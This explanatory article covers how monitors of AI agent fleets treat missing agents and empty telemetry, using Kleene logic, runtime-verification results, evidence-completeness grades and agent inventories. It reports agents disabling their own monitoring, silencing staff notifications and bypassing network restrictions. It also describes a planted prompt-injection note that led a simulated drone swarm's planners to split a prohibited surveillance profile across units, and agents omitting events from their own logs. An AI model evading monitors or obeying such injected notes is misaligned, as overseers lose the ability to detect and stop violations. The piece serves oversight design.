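# How Monitors of AI Agent Fleets Should Treat Missing Agents and Empty Telemetry

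## What silence from an AI agent can mean

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Many organisations plan to rely on agents before they have settled how to oversee them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported having a mature governance model for them.

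One person can monitor one agent by reading its logs, but this quickly becomes impractical with many agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for a common format in which agents report their state, counts 1,225 possible pairwise links among 50 agents, and on each link one agent may be waiting for another whose state it cannot see. Operators therefore use software to monitor the agents. This is easy while reports keep arriving, but when an agent stops reporting, its silence could mean that it has finished its job, crashed, lost its connection, or is still working unmonitored.

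### The basic terms

An agent instance is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own identity and stream of reports. A company that starts the same invoice-reading agent fifty times has fifty instances. A fleet is all the instances that one operator runs and watches together.

Telemetry means the events, logs and measurements that agents and their tools send out. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing it. Code inside the agent's own framework can record model calls and plans as they happen. A gateway or another boundary that the agent's calls must cross can instead record what passes through, without any code inside the agent. The two can fail independently, so when one goes quiet, the other may still be recording.

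A monitor is a program that checks telemetry against stated rules while the agents run. For each rule and period, it gives a verdict of pass, violation, or unknown if the evidence doesn't establish either. A heartbeat is a message that an agent sends at fixed intervals, such as every ten seconds, to show that it is running. An agent with no work has no events to send, so without heartbeats it would look as if it were missing.

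### An example fleet of 200 agents

In a hypothetical fleet, 200 agent instances process a company's supplier invoices. The operator requires a person to approve each payment before an agent releases it. At noon, the operator expects a report from every instance. 190 instances report, and 4 of them say their last task failed. The remaining 10 instances are silent.

Of those 10, 4 have finished their work and exited, 3 have crashed, 2 are running but have lost their connection, and 1 is running but somebody removed its reporting code. The monitor receives nothing from any of them, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The 7 that have stopped can do no further harm, but the 3 still running could release a payment at any moment.

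Silent instances also make the fleet's failure rate uncertain. The reported rate is 4 in 190, or 2.1%. If every silent instance succeeded at its last task, the fleet's rate is 4 in 200, or 2%. If every one failed, it is 14 in 200, or 7%. An alert set to fire above 5% would not fire at the reported rate, even though the true rate could be above 5%.

### Nine causes of silence

| Cause | Can the agent still act? | What it leaves behind |
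|---|---|---|
| Idle | Yes, once work arrives | Heartbeats, if the agent sends them |
| Finished | No | A sign-off message, if the agent sent one |
| Deliberately removed | No | An entry in the log of the person or program that removed it |
| Crashed | No | An unfinished task; an exit record, if another process was supervising |
| Hung | Not while it hangs | An open task with no progress, sometimes with heartbeats |
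| Cut off by the network | Yes | Reports waiting on the agent's own machine; records at any service it can still reach |
| Reports dropped in the collection pipeline | Yes | Gaps in the record; error counts at the collector |
| Reporting switched off | Yes | A change to code or settings; records at the tools it uses |
| Never connected | Yes, if it started at all | An entry in a deployment plan, and no telemetry |

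The causes of silence were hard to tell apart before AI agents existed. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a monitor cannot distinguish an idle machine from one whose reports never arrived. Many logging tools add to the difficulty because they record each operation as a span and export the span only when the operation ends. An agent forty minutes into an operation has therefore sent no span about it. According to Gosmar and colleagues, a missing span can mean that nothing happened, that the pipeline discarded the span during sampling, or that the agent died. Some agents exist only for the length of a single request, so between requests there is no process to send a heartbeat.

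An agent that finishes normally can sign off so that its silence isn't mistaken for a crash. In the ASP draft, it sends a "deregister" message, after which the server lists it as offline and stops expecting heartbeats. Without that message, a normal exit looks the same as a crash. Old records can also make a dead agent look alive. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes teams of coding agents in which restarting the lead agent's session kills all its teammates but leaves their configuration entries in place. Its rule is to accept only a reply to a fresh ping as evidence that a teammate is running, and to let that evidence expire, since a teammate that replied several turns ago may have stopped.

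A crashed process cannot report its own crash, so something else, such as a supervising process, has to report it. A hung agent may still send heartbeats. If a separate thread sends them, they continue after the main work loop has blocked, and a monitor that checks only heartbeats will report the agent as healthy. A monitor can also miss a failure by checking the wrong component, for example by pinging an agent's website instead of the machine that hosts the agent. *Muslim* (2026), on a deployed Arabic voice assistant, reports that the host machine can go silent while the website goes on answering requests normally.

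Reports can also disappear after a healthy agent has sent them. They usually pass through a collector, a program that gathers telemetry and forwards it to the monitor. *Resiliency*, a documentation page for the widely adopted OpenTelemetry standard, describes how its collector handles an outage at the destination. The collector queues data in memory, often up to 1,000 batches by default, and retries for up to five minutes. After that it drops the oldest data, and once the queue is full it drops whatever arrives next. If the collector itself crashes without a copy of the queue on disk, the queue is lost. A ten-minute outage at the destination can therefore leave a gap in the records of all 200 invoice agents, even though none of them had a fault.

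*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of silent failures in one continuously running personal assistant, describes a case in which replies were lost in transit. The agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for its own control messages. From then on, the model answered every user message with only an acknowledgement code, which the gateway removed before delivery. The user received nothing for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed.

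Reporting can also stop because a person or an agent switches it off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). When silence is deliberate, monitors can't assume that the silent agents resemble the reporting ones. As Kekatos and colleagues note, an adversary who suppresses evidence will hide the events that would reveal a violation. Even if all 190 reporting agents in the example followed the payment rule, that is weak evidence about an agent whose reporting was switched off.

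An agent that never connected is the easiest to overlook, because nothing changes when it fails to appear. Wu's assistant had a daily analysis job that its developers had written, tested, registered and deployed. It never ran because nobody had added its line to the scheduler, and a job that never runs produces no log to scan. Heartbeats do not help here, because an ASP server judges lateness by the interval an agent declared when it registered, so it cannot mark an unregistered agent as late. To find such an agent, a monitor needs a list of expected instances from another source.

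### Missing instances and empty telemetry

Missing agents and empty telemetry raise different questions. An instance is missing when no stream carrying its identity reaches the monitor during the period. Telemetry is empty when a stream or query exists but returns nothing. In the invoice fleet, the ten silent agents are missing instances. Suppose one of the other 190 sends its heartbeats on time, but a query for its payments over the last hour returns no rows. The agent may have made no payments, or the payment tool's log may have stopped arriving.

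To interpret silence, an operator needs to know which instances should have been reporting and, when telemetry is empty, whether the instrument was able to return anything. Wu's longest incident shows what can happen when the second check is skipped. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was denying access to scheduled jobs. During the weeks of investigation, the same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, and the diagnosis pipeline recorded their empty output as normal. The fix was to capture each tool's error messages separately and record "access denied" as a finding.

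The documentation for Grafana, a dashboard and alerting product, makes a similar distinction for measurements. A query can fail, succeed but return no data, or return data for some sources but not for one that used to appear. Only the first case produces an error, because in the other two the query has technically worked.

### Why a simple monitor passes silence

Consider the rule "every agent complied". Written formally, with S for the set of agents whose reports the monitor holds and C(x) for "agent x complied", it reads:

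∀x ∈ S: C(x)

"Every agent in the set complied" means that the set contains no agent that failed to comply, so the statement is true when the set is empty. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and programming languages follow the same convention. Python's all() function, for example, returns True for an empty list. If all 200 invoice agents lost their connection at once, a monitor running this check on the reports it held would show full compliance. The error is less obvious with 190 reports, when the check covers only those 190 agents but the screen still reads "every agent".

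Threshold rules can also fail to alert when a source disappears. In Grafana's example, a rule fires when average response time in any region exceeds 2 seconds. Two regions report 1.5 and 1 seconds. An hour later the first reports 1.6 seconds, the second reports nothing, and no alert fires. In Prometheus, the monitoring database behind the example, a comparison returns only the sources whose value exceeds the limit, and each source returned triggers an alert. A source with no value is not returned, so it triggers no alert. Alerting products let operators override this behaviour, but an operator has to choose to do so.

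Silence fails some rules, such as "at least one agent has backed up the ledger" and "at least 195 agents have reported", because an empty set cannot satisfy them. It tends to pass safety rules because most of them are prohibitions, which only the arrival of a forbidden event can break.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how missing telemetry affected the monitor of a four-robot surveillance swarm whose missions were planned by a language model. One rule prohibited the robots from jointly collecting a certain combination of intelligence. When the robots transmitted nothing, the monitor reported a pass at all 72 scored moments, although the robots had already collected the prohibited combination at 36 of them. Those 36 passes were false all-clears, meaning that a violation had occurred but the evidence never reached the monitor. The swarm was small and the researchers simulated its communications,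 but they used the running system's monitor code. They rank a false all-clear as worse than a missed detection because it looks the same as a report from a system with nothing wrong.

### Three decisions inside "alarm or pass?"

Operators often ask whether silence from an agent should count as an alarm or a pass, which combines three decisions: what to believe (the verdict), whom to tell (the alert), and what the agent may do in the meantime (the permission). The verdict should depend only on the evidence. The alert also depends on how disruptive it would be and whether the person receiving it could do anything about the silence. The permission depends on how much damage the agent could do before the facts are known.

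OpenAI's account of its own monitoring describes a procedure that separates these steps. When the monitor identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are to pause the activity, even without proof of a violation.

A step can also accidentally fail to trigger the next one. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment reached a public chatbot by a route that bypassed the network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Detection and alerting had both worked, but the agent was still permitted to continue.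 A monitor's verdict can also fail to produce an alert. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that on 3 October an OpenAI monitor kept running and storing its findings after an agent had turned off the notifications to staff.

In the invoice fleet, the correct verdict on the payment rule for the ten silent agents is "unknown." That verdict does not by itself require waking anyone, since four of the ten have simply finished. It also does not settle whether the ten should keep their power to release payments (failing open) or lose it (failing closed). Three of them could still pay out money, but at noon the operator cannot tell which three, so any restriction meant for those three has to cover all ten.

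## Why a monitor needs a third answer besides pass and violation

Without "unknown" as an answer, a monitor would have to pass all ten silent invoice agents, including the three still running, or report all ten as violations, including the four that finished their work. The operator usually asks about the whole fleet, so the monitor also needs a way to combine 190 definite answers with ten unknown ones.

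### Combining known and unknown answers

The logician Stephen Kleene devised a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses this logic in a monitoring method for systems whose messages may reach the monitor late or never. Runtime verification means checking running systems against formally stated rules. Kleene's tables for "and", "or" and "not" are as follows.

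| A and B | B true | B unknown | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | unknown | false |
| A unknown | unknown | unknown | false |
| A false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B unknown | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | true | true |
| A unknown | true | unknown | unknown |
| A false | true | unknown | false |

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| unknown | unknown |
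| false | true |

Each entry in the truth table comes from trying both true and false for the unknown part. "False and unknown" is false because it comes out false either way. "True and unknown" could come out true or false, so it stays unknown. With false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

With C(x) again meaning that agent x complied, the rule "no agent broke the payment rule" now reads:

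C(1) and C(2) and … and C(200)

The list covers all 200 agents that should be reporting, including the ten that sent no report. Each silent agent is entered as unknown, whereas the simple monitor left it out of the check. If one report shows an unapproved payment, that agent's entry is false and the fleet verdict is a violation, whatever the silent agents did. If all 190 reports are clean, the smallest value in the list is ½, so the verdict is unknown. It stays unknown even if nine of the ten silent agents later send clean records, because the last one may have broken the rule.

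Rules that require something work the opposite way. "At least one agent has backed up the ledger" joins 200 statements, one for each agent, with "or". One report of a backup is enough for a pass, but the monitor cannot declare a violation until all 200 agents have reported.

Many fleet rules involve counting. Suppose the operator allows at most L agents to have failed at their last task. If 4 agents are known to have failed and 10 are silent, the true number of failures is between 4 and 14.

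| Limit L | Comparison with the range 4 to 14 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The known failures already exceed it | Violation |
| 5 | The true count may be above or below it | Unknown |
| 14 | Even ten more failures would not exceed it | Pass |

With k known failures, m silent agents and a limit of L failures, the verdict is a violation if k > L, a pass if k + m ≤ L, and unknown otherwise. For this fleet, every limit from 4 to 13 gives unknown, including the 5% alert threshold of ten agents.

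The pass at a limit of 14 is justified only if each silent agent can add at most one failure and no more than ten agents are silent. A monitor cannot bound the fleet's total payments in the same way, because one silent agent could pay out any sum unless the bank enforces a cap. The number of silent agents comes from the inventory, which lists the agents that should be reporting. If the inventory omitted an eleventh silent agent, the number of failures could reach 15, which would make the pass wrong.

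Kleene's tables sometimes return unknown when the facts allow a definite answer. Suppose a lock service lets exactly one of agents 31 and 32 write to the ledger, and both are silent. "Agent 31 holds the lock" and "agent 32 holds the lock" are both unknown. Joining them with "or" also gives unknown, although one of them must be true. The tables handle one connective at a time and don't account for how two unknowns depend on each other. This limitation deprives the operator of some definite verdicts but never produces a wrong one.

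In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives a definition that avoids this loss. The verdict is true if the rule holds in every execution that fits the observations, false if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise. To apply the definition in full, an operator needs a model of the system to work out the possible executions, and may not have one for a fleet of AI agents.

### An open future and a missing past

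Two executions that fit the same observations can differ in what happens next, or in what has already happened without reaching the monitor.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with the undecided future. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a notation for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In its standard form it judges endless sequences of events, whereas a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore judge a beginning by its possible continuations. The verdict is:

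- true, if every continuation satisfies the rule;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

Their example is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has initialised. For a single invoice, the equivalent is "no payment until approval". The verdict is inconclusive while the log contains neither event. It becomes permanently false if payment comes before approval, and permanently true if approval comes first.

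Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two values misleads its users, who need to distinguish a rule that will hold whatever happens next from one that nobody has broken yet. They translate each rule into a state machine that reads one event at a time and gives a definite verdict at the earliest event that justifies it.

Under this definition, an open-ended prohibition never passes. "No agent ever releases an unapproved payment" is false after the first breach and inconclusive until then. "Agents eventually pay every approved invoice" is always inconclusive. It can't be ruled false while a late payment may still arrive, and it can't be ruled true while a new invoice may go unpaid. Operators can avoid both problems by asking about a period that has already ended. For example, later events cannot change whether agents followed the payment rule between 11 a.m. and noon.

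The verdict for the ten silent agents remains unknown even for that closed hour, because the missing evidence is about past events. Basin and colleagues point out that the definition based on continuations works only if the monitor has received every past event. A monitor that uses this definition treats a log as complete even when ten agents are missing from it.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) identifies the assumption behind this error. Standard runtime verification treats a statement's absence from the record as proof that the statement is false. In the invoice fleet, if a payment record goes missing, the monitor treats the payment as never made and passes the agent, even if the payment broke the rule. If an approval record goes missing, the monitor treats the payment as unapproved and reports a violation by an agent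 that followed the rule.

### Computing a verdict across a gap

Basin and colleagues represent gaps explicitly in the record. Their monitor starts with a single gap from time zero into the indefinite future. When a timestamped event arrives, the monitor splits the gap into an earlier gap, the event and a later gap. When it receives confirmation that nothing happened during a gap, it deletes that gap. Sequence numbers on events can provide this confirmation. The monitor then evaluates the rule with Kleene's tables, treating each remaining gap as a time when an event may or may not have occurred.

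For example, suppose a person must approve each payment within the hour before its release. An agent releases a payment at 11:40. The monitor's record of the preceding hour is complete except for a gap from 11:10 to 11:25, and it shows no approval. An approval at any time in that hour would satisfy the rule, so the rule is equivalent to joining the checks for each time with "or". The check is false for every recorded time and unknown for the gap, so the verdict is unknown.

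If a delayed message then shows an approval at 11:15, the verdict becomes a pass, even though the gaps before and after 11:15 remain. If the approval service instead confirms that it logged nothing between 11:10 and 11:25, the gap disappears and the verdict becomes a violation.

Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap in the log never reverses a definite verdict. They rank the three truth values by how much information each carries, with unknown below true and false. In Kleene's tables, replacing an unknown input with true or false can make an unknown result definite, but it cannot change a result that is already true or false. An operator can therefore act on a violation without waiting for the rest of the log.

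A monitor could instead hold messages back until it can put them in order, but this may delay an alarm that the messages already justify. The prototype by Basin and colleagues handled hundreds to thousands of out-of-order events per second, depending on the rule. Its verdicts depend on the timestamps, so they can be wrong if the agents' clocks are inaccurate.

Rules about running totals need more than the values true, false and unknown. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) represents a gap as all the sequences of events that could have occurred in it, and carries those possibilities through each step of the calculation. The paper's example is a sum that restarts at every reset event.

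In the invoice fleet, the sum could be one agent's payments since midnight. Suppose the agent's log has a gap from 14:00 to 14:20, and the agent reports a $300 payment at 14:30. The monitor can establish that the total changed at 14:30, but not what the total is. At midnight the total resets to zero and is exact again, so the gap doesn't affect the next day's verdicts.

The method of Leucker and colleagues also accepts ranges instead of exact values. If the agent had paid $2,000 before the gap, and the payment tool allows it at most $1,000 in 20 minutes, the total at 14:30 is between $2,300 and $3,300. The agent passes a daily limit of $5,000 because even the highest possible total is below it, just as the fleet passes a limit of 14 failures.

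Leucker and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact start and end of each gap, which they consider reasonable for the embedded software they had in mind. With a remote agent, the last message to arrive may not be the last one sent. So to be safe, the monitor has to start the gap right after the period for which it can fully account for the agent's actions.

An operator who gets an unknown verdict must also decide whether to wait for more events. Ferrando and Malvone help with this decision by splitting the unknown answer. Their monitor returns "?" if later events could still satisfy or violate the rule, and "undefined" if no later event can produce a definite answer. Two intermediate answers cover cases in which only one of the two definite verdicts is still possible. They tested the monitor on a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste, where the monitor sometimes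 cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain.

A monitor could return an undefined verdict if an invoice log records payments and refunds under the same code. If the rule is "no payments before noon" and an entry from 11:30 could be either one, then once noon has passed, the monitor may never be able to tell from the log whether the rule was broken. The operator then has to check another source, such as the bank.

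### Why a monitor with a deadline must sometimes abstain

Better handling of gaps reduces the number of unknown verdicts but cannot eliminate them. Kekatos and colleagues prove this for monitors that must answer by a deadline. They define three properties that an operator would want:

- Sound: the monitor never presents a pass as fully supported when a violation has occurred, and never reports a violation when none has occurred.
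- Decisive: the monitor never answers "unknown".
- Available: the monitor answers by every deadline.

They show that no monitor can have all three if someone can suppress evidence. The proof compares two runs of the system that look identical to the monitor.

A fleet might have a rule that two agents must not pay the same invoice. By noon, agent 12 has reported paying invoice 881, and the monitor has received nothing from agent 47. In the suppressed run, agent 47 also paid invoice 881, but an attacker blocked its report. In the quiet run, agent 47 paid nothing and sent nothing.

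The agents broke the rule in the suppressed run and kept it in the quiet run, but the monitor has the same evidence in both, so it must give the same answer. Answering "pass" would miss the violation in the suppressed run, and answering "violation" would raise a false alarm in the quiet run. Only "unknown" avoids both errors. Choosing between pass and violation at random does not help, because with any odds, the monitor would be wrong at least half the time in one of the two runs.

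The general proof replaces the two payments with a witness set, a finite set of events that together establish a breach. It covers rules for which additional events cannot undo an established breach. Kekatos and colleagues take a witness set that involves at least two agents and in which every event is necessary, and pick one event from it. In one run, that event occurs but its report never arrives. In the other, it does not occur, and the remaining events do not establish a breach.

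The argument also holds without malice, because the monitor would be in the same position if a full queue at a collector dropped agent 47's report.

The need for a third answer depends on the evidence coming from more than one agent. If one agent's own events can establish any breach of a rule, a check running beside that agent can decide whether the rule was broken without sending a message. For instance, a gate on the payment tool can immediately refuse an unapproved payment. A central monitor that reports the gate's decision still has to wait for the gate's message.

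The proof also assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long. If the network guaranteed delivery within two seconds, a longer silence would be evidence. Without such a limit, a blocked message and a slow one look the same.

Finally, the monitor must answer by a deadline. A monitor that could wait indefinitely might be right in the end, but by then the duplicate payment would have left the bank. Bollig describes systems in which an observer is certain to discover a fault eventually, although no fixed waiting time is long enough for every case.

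This result may remind readers of two older ones in distributed computing. The FLP theorem, named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, concerns several processes that must reach agreement when one of them may fail. The CAP theorem concerns data stores that must choose between consistency and availability when the network splits. Kekatos and colleagues note that their result follows from neither. Here a single monitor makes the decision, and the difficulty is evidence it never received.

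### Reporting the evidence along with the finding

A monitor might try to get around the proof by answering "no violation, but some evidence is missing". Kekatos and colleagues count that answer as unknown. Each of their verdicts has two parts: a finding, which is violation, no violation or unknown, and a grade for the completeness of the evidence behind it. From best to worst, the grades are:

- Intact: the monitor can account for all the evidence.
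- Degraded: the order in which events arrived conflicts with the order in which they occurred.
- Incomplete: at least one event is missing.
- Unavailable: a stream that should be reporting has gone silent.

A verdict that draws on several agents takes the worst of their grades. The monitor then applies what Kekatos and colleagues call the downgrade rule.

| Finding from the evidence held | Reported verdict if the evidence is intact | Reported verdict if it is not |
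|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | Violation |
| No violation | Pass | Unknown |

Missing evidence leaves a violation verdict intact only when the recorded events are enough to prove the breach. "A payment without approval" depends partly on the absence of an approval record, so if the approval log has a gap, the correct verdict may be unknown, as it was for the 11:40 payment. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor accepts a claim of absence only when it has a complete list of the agents and every agent concerned has confirmed that its record of the period is complete.

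The downgrade rule is stricter than the counting method because it depends only on whether evidence is missing, while the counting method checks whether the missing evidence could change the answer. With ten agents silent, the downgrade rule grades the fleet's evidence as unavailable and changes the verdict on "at most 14 failures" to unknown, even though the limit would hold whatever those agents reported.

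Both approaches avoid false all-clears when their assumptions hold. A monitor can combine them by calculating the range first and downgrading a pass only if the range extends beyond the limit. This preserves more passes, but it requires an accurate inventory and a reliable cap on what each silent agent could add. If either is in doubt, the stricter rule is the safer default. A pass issued despite gaps should still include its completeness grade, so readers can see that ten agents were missing.

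### Testing the third answer on a swarm

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a simulated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) mission. The swarm described earlier, made up of three aerial drones and one ground vehicle, had to watch two sectors. Its orders prohibited it from entering a restricted zone, and from compiling a complete profile of a protected facility without approval.

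The researchers planted a note in the mission data telling the swarm to divide the profile among the available units. The language-model planners treated it as guidance. One drone collected the facility's coordinates, another took images, a third recorded the facility's communications equipment, and the ground vehicle mapped the access routes.

The swarm broke three mission-level rules even though each platform passed its own checks. It collected the prohibited profile, exceeded its total budget for radio transmissions, and entered the restricted zone without authorisation. In a variation of the test, the swarm had 1,200 bytes to transmit against a total budget of 900, and each platform had a limit of 500. Splitting the data between two platforms broke the individual limit, but splitting it among three or more satisfied every individual check while still exceeding the total budget.

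The researchers ran the mission once without faults, once with one report dropped, and once with one platform jammed so that it sent no reports. Each run had three breaches, so each monitor had nine incidents to find.

| Monitor | No fault | One report dropped | One platform jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each platform | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
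| Central monitor, best-effort delivery | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
| Protocol with completeness grades | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The individual platform checks produced nine false all-clears partly because of how the researchers scored them. Those checks cannot express a rule about the whole swarm, and the researchers counted the mission as cleared whenever all four platforms reported compliance.

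The fairer comparison is between the central monitor and the protocol, which each detected six of the nine incidents. For the remaining three, the central monitor reported a pass and the protocol reported unknown. The dropped report was the one about the images, so the profile looked unfinished. Jamming a platform made both the profile and the transmission total look acceptable. The central monitor could not record that part of its input was missing. The protocol detected no more violations than the central monitor, but it gave no false assurance about the ones it missed.

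Across three other missions with different kinds of rule, the central monitor gave six more false all-clears and the protocol gave none. In 500 randomised missions with one relevant report dropped, the central monitor cleared a real violation every time, and the protocol never did. When the researchers replayed a harmless mission with the same faults, the protocol returned some "unknown" verdicts but no false violations.

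Kekatos and colleagues also tested a monitor that receives summaries instead of individual reports. They divided six platforms into two squads, and each squad's coordinator passed on only its part of the profile. When the image report went missing, the first squad's summary was marked incomplete, and the mission monitor returned unknown. A monitor that ignored the mark returned a pass. An operator who collects telemetry by team or region could make the same mistake if the summaries don't mark gaps.

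The evidence is still limited. Trials larger than the four-platform mission either repeated the same pattern across squads or used synthetic data. The comparison in the table used a simulated message system, although the researchers also ran the mission with real messaging software and simulated flight controls. They treated the protocol's own fault-free run as the correct answer, so the test measures the effect of losing evidence, not whether the rules were well written.

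The protocol also assumes that agents report honestly. In the test, the planted note misled the planners but did not affect the code that reported their actions. The protocol can flag an agent whose messages disappear, but if an agent left a payment out of its own log and numbered the remaining events without a gap, its record would look complete. Kekatos and colleagues say that detecting this requires an independent witness, which in the invoice fleet could be the bank's record of payments. OpenAI's disclosure that agents had launched software with monitoring switched off gives operators reason to doubt that an agent will leave its own reporting intact.

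### Could a monitor always answer "unknown"?

A monitor that always answered "unknown" would never give a false all-clear or a false alarm, and it would meet every deadline, but it would be useless. Kekatos and colleagues exclude it with a fourth requirement, liveness, under which the monitor must reach the correct definite verdict within a bounded delay whenever no event is missing. The monitor may therefore abstain only during that delay or when evidence is missing. Their definition of soundness also rules out a monitor that raises an alarm at every gap, since some of those alarms would be false.

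Liveness does not protect an operator whose telemetry is poor. In another experiment with the swarm, Kekatos and colleagues scored the monitor at 69 moments across runs with no fault, a dropped report and a jammed platform. With full reporting, the monitor returned "unknown" at 26 of them. When they sent only half of the event reports to save bandwidth, it returned "unknown" at all 69. It gave no false all-clears, but it never detected the prohibited profile either. An operator who samples telemetry to cut costs could get the same result.

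An attacker can also force unknown verdicts by keeping agents jammed. The third answer cannot prevent this, but it shows that evidence has been lost.

An operator can check whether a monitor returns "unknown" too readily by reviewing its verdicts for periods in which all the evidence arrived. Once the permitted delay has passed, none of those verdicts should still be unknown. If many verdicts for other periods remain unknown, the operator needs to repair the telemetry or find another source of evidence.

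## Keeping a record of which agents should be reporting

To know that ten agents in the invoice fleet are silent, the operator has to know that 200 should have been reporting at noon. The agents' reports can't supply that number, so the operator has to record it separately.

### Lists built from incoming reports

A monitor can build its own list of agents by adding each one when it first reports and dropping it after a set period without reports. Suppose that period is 15 minutes and the ten silent agents all stopped reporting before 11:45. At noon the list contains only the 190 agents still reporting, so the screen shows 100% coverage. The true coverage, the number of agents reporting divided by the number that should be, is 190 out of 200, or 95%.

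Changing the 15-minute period doesn't solve the problem. A longer period gives the monitor more time to flag a silent agent, but it also keeps finished agents on the list longer. If the monitor never drops an agent, the list fills up with agents that ended weeks ago. No setting helps with an agent that never connected, like the scheduled job in Wu's study that never ran, because the monitor has no first report from it.

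The list therefore has to come from something that can identify an agent before it reports, such as the program that starts it. In *MemMux* (2026), which tests ways of running coding agents in parallel, each launcher starts a set number of agents and reports which processes make up the fleet. An agent that started and then sent nothing would still be on the launcher's list.

Practitioners who contributed to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that organisations need an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Many organisations seem to lack an accurate one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, of whom 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year and 68% reported high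 confidence in their visibility into agents. If both figures cover all the respondents, at least half were highly confident despite having found unknown agents. The survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells software for discovering agents and helped write the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reviews published standards and finds little on managing fleets of agents. Even a risk-management profile written for generative AI leaves organisations to design their own registry of agents and process for removing them.

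### What each entry should contain

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent 47, third start | Matches reports to one running copy |
| Owner | Accounts payable team | Gives alerts a recipient |
| Started by | Scheduler, or a parent agent | Shows who can confirm that it started |
| Reporting interval | 10 seconds | Shows when silence becomes unusual |
| Expected end | 11:50 | Shows when to look for a leave record |
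| Duties | Suppliers 461 to 470 | Shows what work remains if it leaves |
| Leave record | Finished at 11:48, last event 412 | Shows that it ended and how many events it sent |

The program or person starting an agent should add it to the inventory before it takes its first action. If agents register themselves instead, one that crashes during startup will never appear there. An operator can enforce this order by issuing credentials, such as the key to the payment tool, only to agents already in the inventory.

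Each instance also needs its own identity. If ten invoice agents share an account and nine crash, the tenth keeps the account active, which hides the loss of the others. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic accounts, 36% gave agents dedicated identities, and some did both.

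The expected end is a prediction, so the monitor shouldn't treat it as proof that an agent has stopped. An agent due to finish at 11:50 may still be working on a difficult invoice at noon. If the inventory deletes entries at their expected end, the monitor stops looking for agents that have overrun.

A leave record confirms that an agent has gone. An agent that finishes normally can write its own, but after a crash or a removal, the supervising program or the person who removed the agent has to write it. The record's last sequence number lets the monitor check whether it has everything the agent sent. If agent 47's last event was number 412 and the monitor has only events 1 to 409, three events are missing, and the verdict on agent 47 may have to stay unknown even though the agent has gone.

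The operator should also revoke the agent's credentials and note this in the leave record. An agent that is marked as removed but keeps its credentials may still be able to release payments. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey of unknown agents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and according to the survey's announcement, many agents keep their permissions long after their intended use.

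A registry built for another purpose may not work as an inventory. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud that agents search when they need help from other agents. The search returns only published agents, leaving out drafts and deprecated ones, which makes sense for assigning work. But a deprecated agent may still be running, and a monitor that used the same search would drop it from the list of agents that should be reporting.

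The operator should also log every agent's start and departure, so that the monitor can reconstruct which agents should have been reporting at any past hour. If the operator overwrites entries as agents come and go, the inventory will show only which agents should be reporting now.

### Sub-agents, autoscaling and restarts

Some agents start helper agents, or sub-agents, which may run for only a few seconds. If agents send a heartbeat every ten seconds, a sub-agent that runs for four seconds may never send one. The operator can instead require a record when each sub-agent starts and another when it ends. A start record with no matching end record then shows which sub-agent is unaccounted for.

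The parent should register each sub-agent before starting it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes enforcing this at the point where agents connect to other systems. If a copy of an agent isn't registered under its parent, a control there would block any of its interactions that fall under the scheme's rules, though the copy might still run.

These records add little traffic. If each of the 200 invoice agents starts 50 sub-agents an hour, the fleet produces 10,000 start records and 10,000 leave records an hour, which together come to fewer than six a second.

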